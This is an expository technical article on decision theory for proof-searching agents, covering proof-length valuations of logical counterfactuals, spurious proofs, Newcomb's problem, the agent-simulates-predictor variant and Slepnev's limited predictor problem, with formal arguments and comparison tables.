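Suppose an agent choosing between the two bills takes the five. Let H contain the axioms needed to reason about the programs, together with A() = 10. Refuting H means proving that the agent doesn't take the ten, so suppose the denominator in condition 1 is 100,000 symbols. Adding "U() = 0" gives a contradiction in 2,000 symbols, since the code of U implies a payoff of 10. Adding "U() ≠ 0" only shortens the refutation to 99,000 symbols. The upper limits on the values of these two sentences are therefore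 0.02 and 0.99. By condition 3, the value of "U() = 0" is at least 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so it lies between 0.01 and 0.02. For a sentence unrelated to H, both limits are 1, and any value from 0 to 1 is possible.

These values need not be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and V gives ½ to every statement that the event is among a particular one, two or three of them. V satisfies conditions 3 and 5. The four statements of the form "it is one of these three" have a total value of 2. If the market's prices came from a probability distribution, the prices of these four would add up to 3, so a trader who bet against all four would gain 1. The market therefore can't use a probability distribution, and its prices satisfy the weaker condition 5 instead.

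### What the market theorem proves

*Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof* considers a combined trader that pools many strategies and changes its bets continuously as prices change. The main theorem is that there are always prices at which this trader can't make a profit, whichever permitted V is the true one. These prices satisfy conditions 3 to 5, and ψ costs at least as much as φ whenever φ implies ψ by propositional logic given H.

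Each bet is against some sentence and pays the sentence's price minus its true value. Any starting prices determine the bets the trader would make, and the proof maps them to the prices that minimize the total price of the sentences bet against. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some prices already minimize this total for the bets the trader would make at those prices. No permitted assignment of values V gives those sentences a lower total, so the trader gains nothing. A computer can find prices close enough to these by brute force that the trader can make only a tiny profit.

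The proof defers the lemma connecting the permitted values to the prices, but the lemma follows quickly from the conditions. If φ implies ψ, then "not φ, or ψ" has value 1. By condition 5, V(¬φ) + V(ψ) is at least 1, so V(ψ) is at least V(φ). Every permitted V therefore meets the requirements for prices.

The theorem also assumes that a V with all five properties exists, which the original proposal established only for the first four. For the finitely many sentences that matter to a given set of bets, we can fill this gap:

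1. Let c(φ) be the smallest total of the upper limits for any list of sentences such that φ implies at least one of them, with a maximum of 1. This satisfies every condition except perhaps the third. In particular, c(H) = 1. If H implies that at least one sentence on a list holds, the disproofs of those sentences combine into a disproof of a propositional consequence of H, so their limits add up to at least 1.
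2. Suppose c(φ) + c(¬φ) is more than 1 for some φ. Let t = 1 − c(¬φ), and lower the value of every sentence ψ to t + c(ψ and not φ) wherever that is less than c(ψ). The value of φ drops to t, H keeps the value 1, and condition 5 still holds.
3. Among all the functions that lie below the original c and meet these conditions, there is one that can't be lowered any further. By step 2, it gives φ and ¬φ values that add up to exactly 1.

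The theorem is about consistent pricing and doesn't show that the prices match intuitive counterfactuals. The prices probably also fail on Eisenstat's bounded example. Suppose H contains A() = 1 but not the consistency of Peano Arithmetic. Adding "U() = 10" then leads to a contradiction in a few thousand symbols, while deriving a contradiction from H alone seems to need a proof that the agent's search fails. Unless that proof becomes much shorter when propositional steps don't count toward its length, the market has to price "U() = 10" near 0.

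### How much depends on the way proofs are written

All these proposals compare proof lengths, which depend on the proof system. Suppose φ has a proof of 600 symbols and ¬φ has one of 900, giving φ a valuation of 0.6. If a new abbreviation shortens the second proof to 400 symbols, the valuation drops to 0.4, though the same sentences remain provable.

Mathematicians often add useful theorems to the facts they take for granted. In Eisenstat's first example, the payoff of 10 received the higher valuation because the proof of its negation included a long proof of the second incompleteness theorem. With a 500-symbol proof that the payoff is 10 and a 50,000-symbol proof that it is not, the valuation was 0.99. If taking the incompleteness theorem as an axiom cut the longer proof to 1,000 symbols, the valuation would be only 0.67. Adding a theorem to its axioms would thus make a reasoner less confident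 in the correct counterfactual.

For any single decision problem, a designer can choose any conditional that S proves and make it an axiom. This leaves the set of theorems unchanged and gives that conditional the shortest possible proof. A comparison of proof lengths is more meaningful when it holds for a whole family of problems with a growing limit n, because a finite number of new axioms can't list every case. Translating between ordinary proof formats usually changes lengths by at most a polynomial, so a change of format may remove a factor-of-two difference but not an exponential one.

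In Eisenstat's bounded example, the wrong conditional has an exponentially shorter proof than the right one, so the failure does not come from the choice of notation. Adding the consistency axiom reverses the comparison, but this strengthens the system rather than rewriting the same proofs.

Donald Hobson tried to make proof length less arbitrary by treating logic as a graph. Each proposition is a node, and an edge joins two propositions if a single substitution turns one into the other, such as replacing "p and q" with "q and p". A proof of a proposition is a path to it from the node for "true". Hobson also defined when two theories are rewritings of each other. For example, one theory of the integers might have symbols for adding and subtracting 1, and another might have symbols for adding 2, subtracting 3 and adding 5. Adding 1 takes one symbol in the first theory and three in the second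 (2 + 2 − 3), but both theories make the same distinctions. Hobson hoped to average over all equivalent theories, giving simpler ones more weight, though the result would still depend on how one measures simplicity.

Bunthut (2020), in *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, uses the same graph to imitate the cut in a causal model. To test whether a proposition e would hold, Bunthut chooses a set C of propositions that every path from "true" to e passes through. Bunthut then blocks the steps that lead to members of C or their negations from propositions provable without C, and declares each member true or false as the counterfactual requires. If a path now leads from these assumptions to e, and none leads to a contradiction, e would hold. Blocking a single proposition wouldn't be enough, because the same proofs could go through its double negation.

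This construction addresses Eisenstat's complaint about backward reasoning more directly than comparing proof lengths does. But Bunthut found no rule for choosing C when the condition is a single sentence such as A() = 1, and said the method was not yet workable.

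## Agents that can compute what their predictor will say

A proof-searching agent can also do badly because it proves too much about another program. This happens in a variant of Newcomb's problem where the other program tries to predict the agent.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. An agent faces a large opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. It may take only the large box or both. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the large box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

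| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the large box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column, and the agent can no longer change what the boxes contain. Yet agents who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

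Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a person whose thoughts the predictor simulates. This person cannot rule out being the simulated participant, and if they are, their decision causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. That gives them a reason to take one box, unless they care only about their own fate and expect the simulation to end soon after they decide. The paper also warns that the right decision for an AI in such a problem may not be right for a human.

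The simplest predictor of a proof-searching agent A runs A. Let A() = 1 mean that the agent takes only the large box, and A() = 2 that it takes both. The world program U calls A twice, once to fill the box and once to pay out. U's code is enough to prove "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000", so Slepnev's agent takes one box. The agent doesn't need to determine the prediction separately, because the prediction and the action are the same output.

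### When the agent has more computing power

Gary Drescher described a variant of Newcomb's problem, now called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. The predictor can't run the agent to the end, but it can reason about the agent in general terms. It might conclude that the agent will compute the prediction, treat it as settled and take both boxes whatever the prediction is. The predictor then leaves the large box empty.

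Here is a version in which both programs search for proofs in S:

```
P():  look for a proof in S, of at most N symbols, of "A() = 1"
      if there is one, return 1
      otherwise, return 2

U():  large = 1,000,000 if P() = 1, otherwise 0
      if A() = 1, return large
      if A() = 2, return large + 1,000
```

A is Slepnev's first agent. It collects every theorem about its payoffs that it can prove in at most M symbols, then takes the action in the theorem with the largest payoff. M is so much larger than N that a proof in S within this limit can go through P's whole search and show what P returns.

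1. Suppose P finds a proof that A() = 1. Then P() = 1, and the agent can prove this. So it finds the theorem "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,001,000", which promises the highest payoff there is, and takes both boxes. S would have proved something false, so if S is sound, P finds no such proof.
2. P therefore returns 2, and the large box is empty.
3. The agent proves that P() = 2. It finds "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000", takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

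The extra computing power hurts the agent because of how it uses the theorem P() = 2. Once it has that theorem, it compares its two actions with the contents of the large box held fixed, as if the box were transparent, so taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more.

A reader asked Slepnev why the agent doesn't take one box, since agents that do find the box full. Slepnev answered that the agent finds no proof that taking one box leads to a prediction that it will take one box. To prove this, the agent would have to know that it will use only a small part of its computing power, and nothing in its design lets it stop computing early.

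The same trouble arises in bargaining. Two players each write down a sum. If the total is $10 or less, each gets the sum they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. Two equally powerful programs might settle on $5 each. But a much weaker player can demand $9, knowing that a stronger opponent will work out this demand and respond with $1. Thirteen years after Slepnev listed both problems as open, another participant in the discussion still considered them unsolved.

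### Longer searches and stronger axioms

More computing power can mean a longer search, but stronger axioms can also make a program more powerful. Keeping both programs in S and exchanging their limits isolates the effect of search length, because the predictor then searches much longer proofs than the agent. If the agent takes one box, a step-by-step record of its run proves that it does, and this proof is short enough for P to find. S can prove this general fact in a few symbols, so the agent finds the theorem "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000". It can't find a theorem with a higher payoff, because acting on it would mean that S had proved something false. The agent therefore takes one box and gets the million.

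Stronger axioms do something else, which two formal cases bring out. They use Peano Arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound. Both cases depend on this lemma:

**Lemma.** Let A be a program with a parameter N that returns 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC can prove in about lg N symbols that A halts within some definite number of steps. Then ZFC can also prove in about lg N symbols that A() = 1 if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves A() = 1.

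ZFC proves that Peano Arithmetic is sound, so if Peano Arithmetic proves A() = 1, then A() = 1. Conversely, A's run is finite, so if A() = 1, there is a Peano Arithmetic proof of this that goes through the run step by step. The ZFC proof is short because it only shows that this longer proof exists, without writing out the run.

**The agent trusts the predictor.** The predictor searches through proofs in Peano Arithmetic, with no limit, until it finds one that shows which action the agent takes. The agent searches only ZFC proofs of at most N symbols. It looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action named in the first proof it finds. If it finds none, it takes both boxes.

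By the lemma, ZFC quickly proves that the predictor is right, and therefore that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. The agent first searches for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. This search fails, because if the agent found such a proof, it would take that action, and the accurate predictor would make the theorem false. The agent then finds the proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and takes one box. Its run is finite, so Peano Arithmetic proves that it takes one box, and the predictor fills the large box.

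**The agent simulates the predictor.** Now exchange the two kinds of search. The predictor has ZFC and a limit of N symbols, while the agent has Peano Arithmetic and no limit. The predictor can reason as follows:

1. Suppose the predictor fills the box. By the lemma, Peano Arithmetic proves that it does, and so proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. Since Peano Arithmetic is sound, it doesn't prove the same of taking one box. So the agent takes both.
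2. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty. Peano Arithmetic proves this too, and so proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000. It can't prove that any action yields more, because the agent would act on the theorem and make it false. So the agent again takes both.

This argument takes few symbols in ZFC, so for large N the predictor proves that the agent takes both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. This formalizes Drescher's general reasoning, since the predictor deduces what the agent will do before settling its own prediction.

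| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, high limit | S, low limit | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| S, low limit | S, high limit | One box | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC, up to N symbols | Peano Arithmetic, no limit | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Peano Arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, up to N symbols | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In every row, the agent does well when its search is the shorter one. The stronger axioms let the program with the shorter search prove what the other program does without having to follow it step by step. In the third row, the agent needs these axioms because the predictor acts on the first proof it finds about either action. Only a system that proves Peano Arithmetic consistent can rule out a false proof that comes first.

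One commenter saw a possible defence of the agent in the last row. Peano Arithmetic can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that its predictor is reliable and may be right to take both boxes. The commenter still worried that the agent proves that taking one box yields $0 and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. Stronger axioms wouldn't help the agent, because it would still compute the prediction and treat it as fixed.

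These results don't depend on the limit N. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, replaces the limited ZFC search with an oracle that reports whether ZFC proves a sentence. The other program gets a more powerful oracle, which reports whether a sentence can be proved from Peano Arithmetic plus every true sentence of the form "for every n, φ(n)", where a finite calculation can check φ(n) for each n. ZFC again proves that this system gives the right answer to every question about the programs, and both cases have the same results as before.

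### Letting a proof take its own length into account

A reader of Slepnev's post on the problem suggested that the agent could recognize that acting on a long proof leads to a lower payoff. If a proof may use its own length as a premise, both programs can prove that an agent gets $1,000 or $0 when it acts on a proof that is too long for the predictor. A short proof could show a payoff of $1,000,000, so the agent would prefer to act on that one.

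Proof length here is a fact about the world that affects the payoff. This differs from comparing lengths to decide which conditional to believe.

Slepnev agreed that the agent can prove such a warning about long proofs, but said that the existing design gives it no way to respond. The agent loses only when it acts on the long proof, so it would have to be able to find the proof and ignore it. Slepnev wanted a decision theory that does this automatically but didn't have one.

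Even with a suitable rule, the predictor would have to prove that the agent acts on the short proof. If the agent goes on to examine billions of longer proofs, the predictor needs a brief argument that none of them changes the agent's decision, and proving that a search fails is often hard. A rule that ignored every proof longer than N symbols would make the argument easy, but someone would have to supply N. Nesov suggested instead that the agent decide quickly, before it simulates the predictor, which leads to agents that keep within their predictor's time limit.

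### Treating the prediction as the agent's own choice

Another participant, gRR, tried to let the agent know the prediction without holding it fixed. The agent lists the programs that U calls and tries to prove that each one's output equals A's. Wherever it succeeds, it replaces the call with a blank. It then fills every blank with the same action and checks what U returns. If it can prove that the predictor's output matches its own, taking one box gives $1,000,000 and taking both gives $1,000, so it takes one box.

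The method needs U to contain a recognisable call to the predictor, and gRR had no general solution for worlds where the code disguises that call. The reply also compared the method to an older proposal, in which the agent looks for any function U′ such that U() provably equals U′(A()), and then picks the action that maximises U′. Spurious proofs recur there in a new form, because many functions meet this condition. With an unlucky search order, the agent might first find the function that returns 1,000 for every action. It would then have no reason to prefer one box and would take both, which would make U() = 1,000 true.

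In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski's remedy is for the agent to choose a policy, a rule for what to do given what it learns later, and follow it even after computing the prediction. The agent chooses the policy using early prices from a logical inductor, the market that prices mathematical sentences. These prices don't yet reflect what the predictor will say, and they can still link the agent's choice to the prediction.

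This gives the right answer in the agent simulates predictor problem, but Demski also called it "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". One difficulty is deciding at which stage the agent should choose its policy. If it chooses too early, it knows too little to choose well, and if it waits too long, it already knows the prediction.

### Mennen's approach

Alex Mennen proposed an agent that also works with probabilities. It uses a logical uncertainty engine, which is any method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent hasn't settled. The agent uses the engine to estimate the expected payoff conditional on each output, then chooses the output with the highest estimate. It has to choose early enough for the predictor to simulate it, and the engine has to rate the predictor as likely to be correct.

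Probabilities are useful when the predictor searches longer and has stronger axioms than the agent. The agent then can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, but it can consider this very likely. A commenter doubted that this is enough for the agent to take one box.

Suppose an inconsistent predictor would fill the large box whatever the agent does. The agent reasons that if it took both boxes, either it would have made a foolish mistake, or the predictor's axioms would be inconsistent and the large box would be full. If it trusts itself enough, it considers the second explanation far more likely, so it expects nearly $1,001,000 from taking both boxes and at most $1,000,000 from taking one.

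Some made-up numbers show how little self-trust this takes. Let q be the probability that the predictor is inconsistent and the agent takes both boxes, and s the probability that the predictor is consistent and the agent takes both by mistake. The expected payoff of taking both is then

1,000 + 1,000,000 · q / (q + s).

This exceeds $1,000,000 when s is less than q/999. If q is 1%, the agent prefers to take both boxes when it puts the chance of such a mistake below about 1 in 100,000.

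Mennen conceded that the problem was more serious than it first seemed. The agent behaves sensibly only if it doesn't trust itself too much, but an agent that makes a series of decisions must rely on its own later choices. Mennen would have preferred a counterfactual estimate to a conditional one, but had no coherent way to define it. The problem depends on how the predictor is built. If an inconsistent predictor left the box empty, taking both boxes would no longer look like evidence that the box was full.

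Two further objections concerned worlds where the agent needs the simulation. In one, the agent has to output a simulation of the predictor along with its choice. Mennen suggested splitting the output into parts and choosing each part separately, while a simpler subroutine runs the simulation. The agent would need some heuristic for finding a good split early enough for the predictor to follow. In the other, the agent needs the result of the simulation as a key, and Mennen had no good answer to this objection.

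### Is taking both boxes a mistake?

One defense of the agent is that the fault lies in the problem. In an early discussion, a participant compared the predictor to a rock, arguing that its output doesn't depend on the agent's decision and that the problem merely stipulates that it predicts the agent will take two boxes. Another participant replied that the predictor reaches its answer by reasoning about the agent. The formal cases support this reply, because the predictor's proof relies on the agent's search rule, and a different rule could lead to a different prediction.

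*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* raises a better objection, which is that the problem may be unfair. No one would blame a decision theory for losing in a world that rewards only agents who choose the alphabetically first option. Newcomb's problem seems fairer because the payoff depends only on what the agent decides. In Drescher's variant, the payoff also depends on how the agent decides. The predictor can follow only sufficiently simple algorithms, so two agents that both take one box can find different amounts in it.

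A commenter answered with a long series of such problems, in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. The predictor will eventually predict any agent with a regular policy, whatever the agent's source code, so only the policy matters. That makes the repeated problem fair, but it doesn't settle whether a problem posed only once is fair.

Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who studies agents through learning theory, argued about the repeated version. Kosoy held that an agent that cares little about the future should take both boxes. Suppose that doing so gains $1,000 now but loses $1,000,000 in the next round, because the predictor has learned to expect it. Taking both then benefits the agent only if it values a dollar next round at less than a tenth of a cent today. In Kosoy's view, such an agent gets what it wants, and if it could make a commitment that the predictor can see, it would do so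 and collect the million.

Demski thought this overlooked the mistake. If both programs can compute before the first round, the predictor may be right from the start. The kind of agent that takes one box would then earn more in that first round, so steep discounting can't justify the loss. Patience doesn't remove the loss either, because in a known last round the agent has no future earnings to protect. The predictor can work out that the agent will take both boxes then, and the same reasoning can apply to each earlier round in turn.

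Kosoy doubted that the assumptions were consistent, because an agent with far more computing power than the predictor could work out the prediction and do the opposite, which would make the predictor unreliable. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no reason to. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor is right in the first round. If it learned this from meeting many predictors, it would also learn that taking one box is correlated with the box being full.

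They came closest to agreement when Demski stopped assuming that an agent decides only at the end of deliberation. An agent could practise on smaller problems, notice that deciding early helps in some of them, and choose while a slower predictor can still follow its reasoning. Kosoy found this reasonable and sketched a learning agent that would do it. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's state and tries to simulate the agent. It succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs more computation than the predictor can do. The agent can learn from experience that if it avoids such programs and takes one box, it finds the box full. It may also learn exactly how the predictor responds to each state, but that knowledge guarantees a lower payoff, so the agent doesn't act on it.

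## Agents that must decide within their predictor's time limit

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent, the agent can only benefit from taking one box if it does so before the predictor stops. In 2012 Slepnev turned this into the limited predictor problem, giving much of the credit to Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory. The predictor runs the agent for N steps:

```
P():  run A for N steps
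      if A returns 1 in that time, return 1
      otherwise, return 2

U():  large = 1,000,000 if P() = 1, otherwise 0
      if A() = 1, return large
      if A() = 2, return large + 1,000
```

As before, 1 means taking only the large box and 2 means taking both.

| | Agent halts within N steps | Agent halts later |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the large box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

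No agent can get $1,001,000, because the predictor fills the large box only after seeing the agent take one box. An agent that has missed the deadline should take both boxes.

The program "return 1" wins easily, but Slepnev didn't count it as a solution. The aim is a single agent that handles all sufficiently similar problems, including one where the two actions are switched. Such an agent has to read U, find an argument for an action and halt, all within N steps.

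An agent with a halting oracle can easily decide within the time limit. Slepnev's earlier oracle agent needs at most ten questions here, two for the diagonal rule and one for each of the eight pairs of an action and a payoff. If writing and asking each question takes 10,000 steps, the agent halts within about 100,000 steps. S can prove this bound, so if N is larger, S proves that the predictor is right, and the agent takes one box.

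Without an oracle, the agent must search for proofs itself. A reader asked whether N could at least be large enough for the agent to parse the problem. Slepnev agreed, and had at first expected to find one program that worked for every N above some bound.

### When N has no short description

The obstacle is that N may be hard to describe. *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability* (2009) explains that a sequence is random in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity if no description of it is shorter than the sequence itself. Most sequences are close to random in this sense. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions of under 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

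Let N be a random number with 1,000 binary digits, which makes it at most about 10³⁰¹.

1. The predictor's code determines N, so it can't be much shorter than 1,000 bits.
2. A proof about U has to state what it proves, and that statement contains the code of U. Suppose the rest of the code and the proof take another 2,000 bits. The proof then has 3,000.
3. An agent that tries shorter texts first has to go through about 2³⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰³, texts before it reaches the proof.
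4. Even at one text per step, the predictor stops long before that and leaves the large box empty.

A larger N doesn't help, because doubling N adds one bit to the description of N and so to every relevant proof. This doubles the number of texts to check.

A larger alphabet makes no difference either, since it shortens the proof but increases the number of texts of each length. The argument assumes that the proof contains the full code of U and that the agent tries every text in order of length. It need not apply to other kinds of search.

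### An agent that tracks its own running time

If N is large but has a short definition, the proof can be short too. Slepnev's agent for this case extends the design that measures the length of its proofs before applying the diagonal rule. Arranged in rounds, it works like this:

```
A():  for L = 1, 2, 3, ...
        1. check all texts of at most L symbols for proofs of
             "if A() = a and A halts in fewer than g(L) steps,
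              then U() = u"
           if some action a has no such proof, go to the next L
        2. check all texts of at most f(L) symbols for a proof of
             "if A halts in fewer than g(L) steps, then A() ≠ a"
           if there is one, return the a in the first one found
        3. return the a with the largest u from step 1
```

Here f is a fast-growing function such as 10ᴸ, and g(L) is an upper bound on the agent's total running time if it stops in round L. The designer works out a formula for g in advance and writes it into the agent's code. With an alphabet of ten symbols, step 2 checks roughly 10 to the power f(L) texts. Checking one text takes at most some power of f(L) steps, and everything before step 2 takes far less time, so 10 to the power 2f(L) is a safe choice for g(L). The agent only looks for sentences that contain the expression "g(L)", so it never has to calculate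 this enormous number.

For rounds with g(L) ≤ N, two theorems follow from the code of U. If the agent takes one box in fewer than g(L) steps, the predictor detects this choice and U returns 1,000,000. If the agent takes both boxes, the predictor never detects it taking one, so U returns 1,000. Neither proof has to trace the agent's search.

Suppose that g(L₀) ≤ N, and that in every round up to L₀ both natural theorems have proofs of at most L₀ symbols. Then the agent takes one box in time:

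1. Step 1 succeeds in round L₀ at the latest. Let L be the round in which the agent stops. It halts in fewer than g(L) steps, and so in fewer than N.
2. Step 2 finds no proof. As with the usual diagonal rule, the agent would act against it at once, and S would be inconsistent.
3. Suppose step 1 found a wrong payoff for some action a. Together with the natural theorem, this would prove that the agent can't return a in fewer than g(L) steps. The combined proof has at most L + L₀ symbols plus a few more. If f(L) is at least that large, step 2 would find it, which is impossible.
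4. So step 1 finds the payoffs 1,000,000 and 1,000. The agent takes one box, and the predictor fills it.

The condition on f in step 3 is easy to meet. Every proof found in step 1 contains U's code, so L is at least the length of that code. If the code has 500 symbols, f(L) is at least 10⁵⁰⁰.

The usual diagonal rule looks for a proof of "A() ≠ a". The rule in step 2 has to look for a proof of the weaker sentence that A() does not return a within g(L) steps, because two conflicting payoffs for a don't rule out that the agent returns a later. The search also has to stop at proofs of f(L) symbols, because the time it takes counts toward the predictor's limit. Nearly all of the agent's running time goes into this rule.

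### How large N has to be

Suppose the natural proofs take 5,000 symbols, plus the symbols needed to define N. If f(L) = 10ᴸ, N must be at least 10 to the power 2 × 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

| N | Symbols needed to write N | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A random number with 301 digits | 301 | No |
| 10^(10^1000) | 10 | No |
| 10^(10^10000) | 11 | Yes |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 5 | Yes |

A reader suggested the last number in reply to the argument about random N. It is a tower of more than seven trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to define the arrows used to write it.

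A smaller f lowers the requirement. With f(L) = 3L, the bound g(L) can be 10⁴ᴸ, so 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps are enough for proofs of 5,000 symbols. But the diagonal rule may then miss a spurious proof if the natural proof is more than about twice as long. For a random N, no choice of f helps, because step 1 alone takes too long.

### Does the agent have to mention its running time?

One reader wondered why the agent needs the clause about halting in fewer than g(L) steps, since it could look for a proof of "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000", as earlier agents do. Slepnev doubted that the agent would find one. A proof in S would have to show that if the agent takes one box, it does so in time, which seems to require proving that the agent's own search succeeds early. The reader agreed that no short proof was obvious.

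For some families of problems, the bounded Löb theorem provides one. Suppose we remove the clause from both searches and set N = g(k). Let p(k) be the sentence "if the agent takes one box, U returns 1,000,000".

1. Inside S, suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. The theorem that taking both boxes yields 1,000 has a short proof as well, so for large k the agent has a theorem for each action by round k.
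2. The agent therefore halts within g(k) steps, and the predictor sees what it does. So p(k) is true.

One proof in S covers all large k, as the theorem requires. Above some threshold, p(k) then has a proof whose length grows only like lg k, and the agent finds it well within its time limit. So the reader was right that the clause isn't always necessary. But including it makes the natural proof straightforward, and the guarantee then doesn't depend on a threshold that nobody has calculated.

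### Better search, supplied proofs and a known N

When N is random, much of a proof about U is text copied from U, and an agent wastes time guessing that text symbol by symbol. It could instead search through short programs that take the code of U as input and print a proof. Leonid Levin's universal search does this by running all programs in parallel, with more time for the shorter ones, and checking what they print.

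For every N, the natural proof copies the code, substitutes N into a general argument, and compares N with the time bound digit by digit. A single program can therefore print the proof for any N in time that grows like a power of lg N. If this program has 5,000 symbols, the search takes about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps times a power of lg N. That is far less than N when N is a random 30,000-digit number, even though every relevant proof contains those digits.

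The diagonal rule can use the same kind of search. If two short programs print proofs of conflicting payoffs, a program about as long as the two combined prints the proof that triggers the rule. Covering programs of up to 15,000 symbols takes about 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps times a power of lg N, which is still within the predictor's time limit. The time bound in the agent's sentences would have to depend on the length of U's code as well as on L. With that change, the agent should take one box for every sufficiently large N, random or not. Slepnev's argument therefore rules out searching texts in order of length, but not solving the problem. Neither search can handle the random N with 1,000 bits.

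For that N, someone else could give the agent a proof. Checking a proof of 20,000 bits might take 400 million steps if the time grows with the square of the length, which is well within the predictor's limit of about 10³⁰¹. But even a valid proof can mislead the agent. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that takes the worse action because of a valid proof from another program. The agent can't protect itself with an exhaustive diagonal rule, because a rule that covered proofs of more than 1,000 bits would take more than N steps. It has to trust whoever supplies the proof or find a faster way to rule out spurious proofs.

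A designer who knows N in advance can store the natural proofs in the agent, which then only has to check them. But switching the two actions would make the stored proofs useless, and the agent would have to search again. A more flexible option is to give S an abbreviation for the code of U and an axiom that N exceeds the time bound. The agent can then search for proofs that don't spell out N. This helps only if the rest of the proof is short enough to find within N steps. With the 1,000-bit N, the remaining 2,000 bits of the proof would still be too many.

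### Deciding early against a predictor that searches for proofs

Nesov tried to make early decisions work in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, where the predictor searches for a proof that the agent takes one box. An extra rule has the agent take both boxes if it proves within M steps that the predictor expects it to take one box.

If the predictor's proofs are sound, the agent never proves within M steps that the predictor expects one box. The predictor expects one box only when it has a proof that the agent takes one box. If the agent also proved that prediction within M steps, the rule would make it take two boxes, and the predictor's proof would be wrong. The agent may still be able to prove "if I take one box, the predictor expects one box" and act on that.

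Dai objected that an agent that searches all proofs up to some length must eventually find the step-by-step record of the predictor's run, which shows what it predicts. Nesov answered that the agent decides long before it reaches that record, and that M is very small compared with what the agent could compute. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat in this way. Nesov had no complete algorithm, and listed proving that the agent and the predictor both settle on one box as an open problem.

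The limited predictor problem is easier in this respect because the predictor only has to watch the agent halt, whereas Nesov's predictor has to prove that the agent will stop searching early and won't change its choice.

### When a limited agent succeeds

An agent can get the million without having more computing power than its predictor. Slepnev's guarantee requires that S can prove g(L) ≤ N in a round where the natural proofs fit within L symbols, and that no spurious proof is so much shorter than the natural ones that the diagonal rule misses it. If N is large enough to meet these conditions, increasing N further does no harm as long as N's definition stays short.

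The guarantee also extends beyond Newcomb's problem to worlds where the payoff depends only on the agent's action and running time, and returning the same action earlier never lowers the payoff. It wouldn't cover a world that rewards only agents that run for at least a billion steps, because the agent would have to waste time on purpose, and a proof that it halts in fewer than g(L) steps wouldn't determine its payoff. Slepnev thought that a cleverer program could choose its running time along with its action, but didn't construct one.
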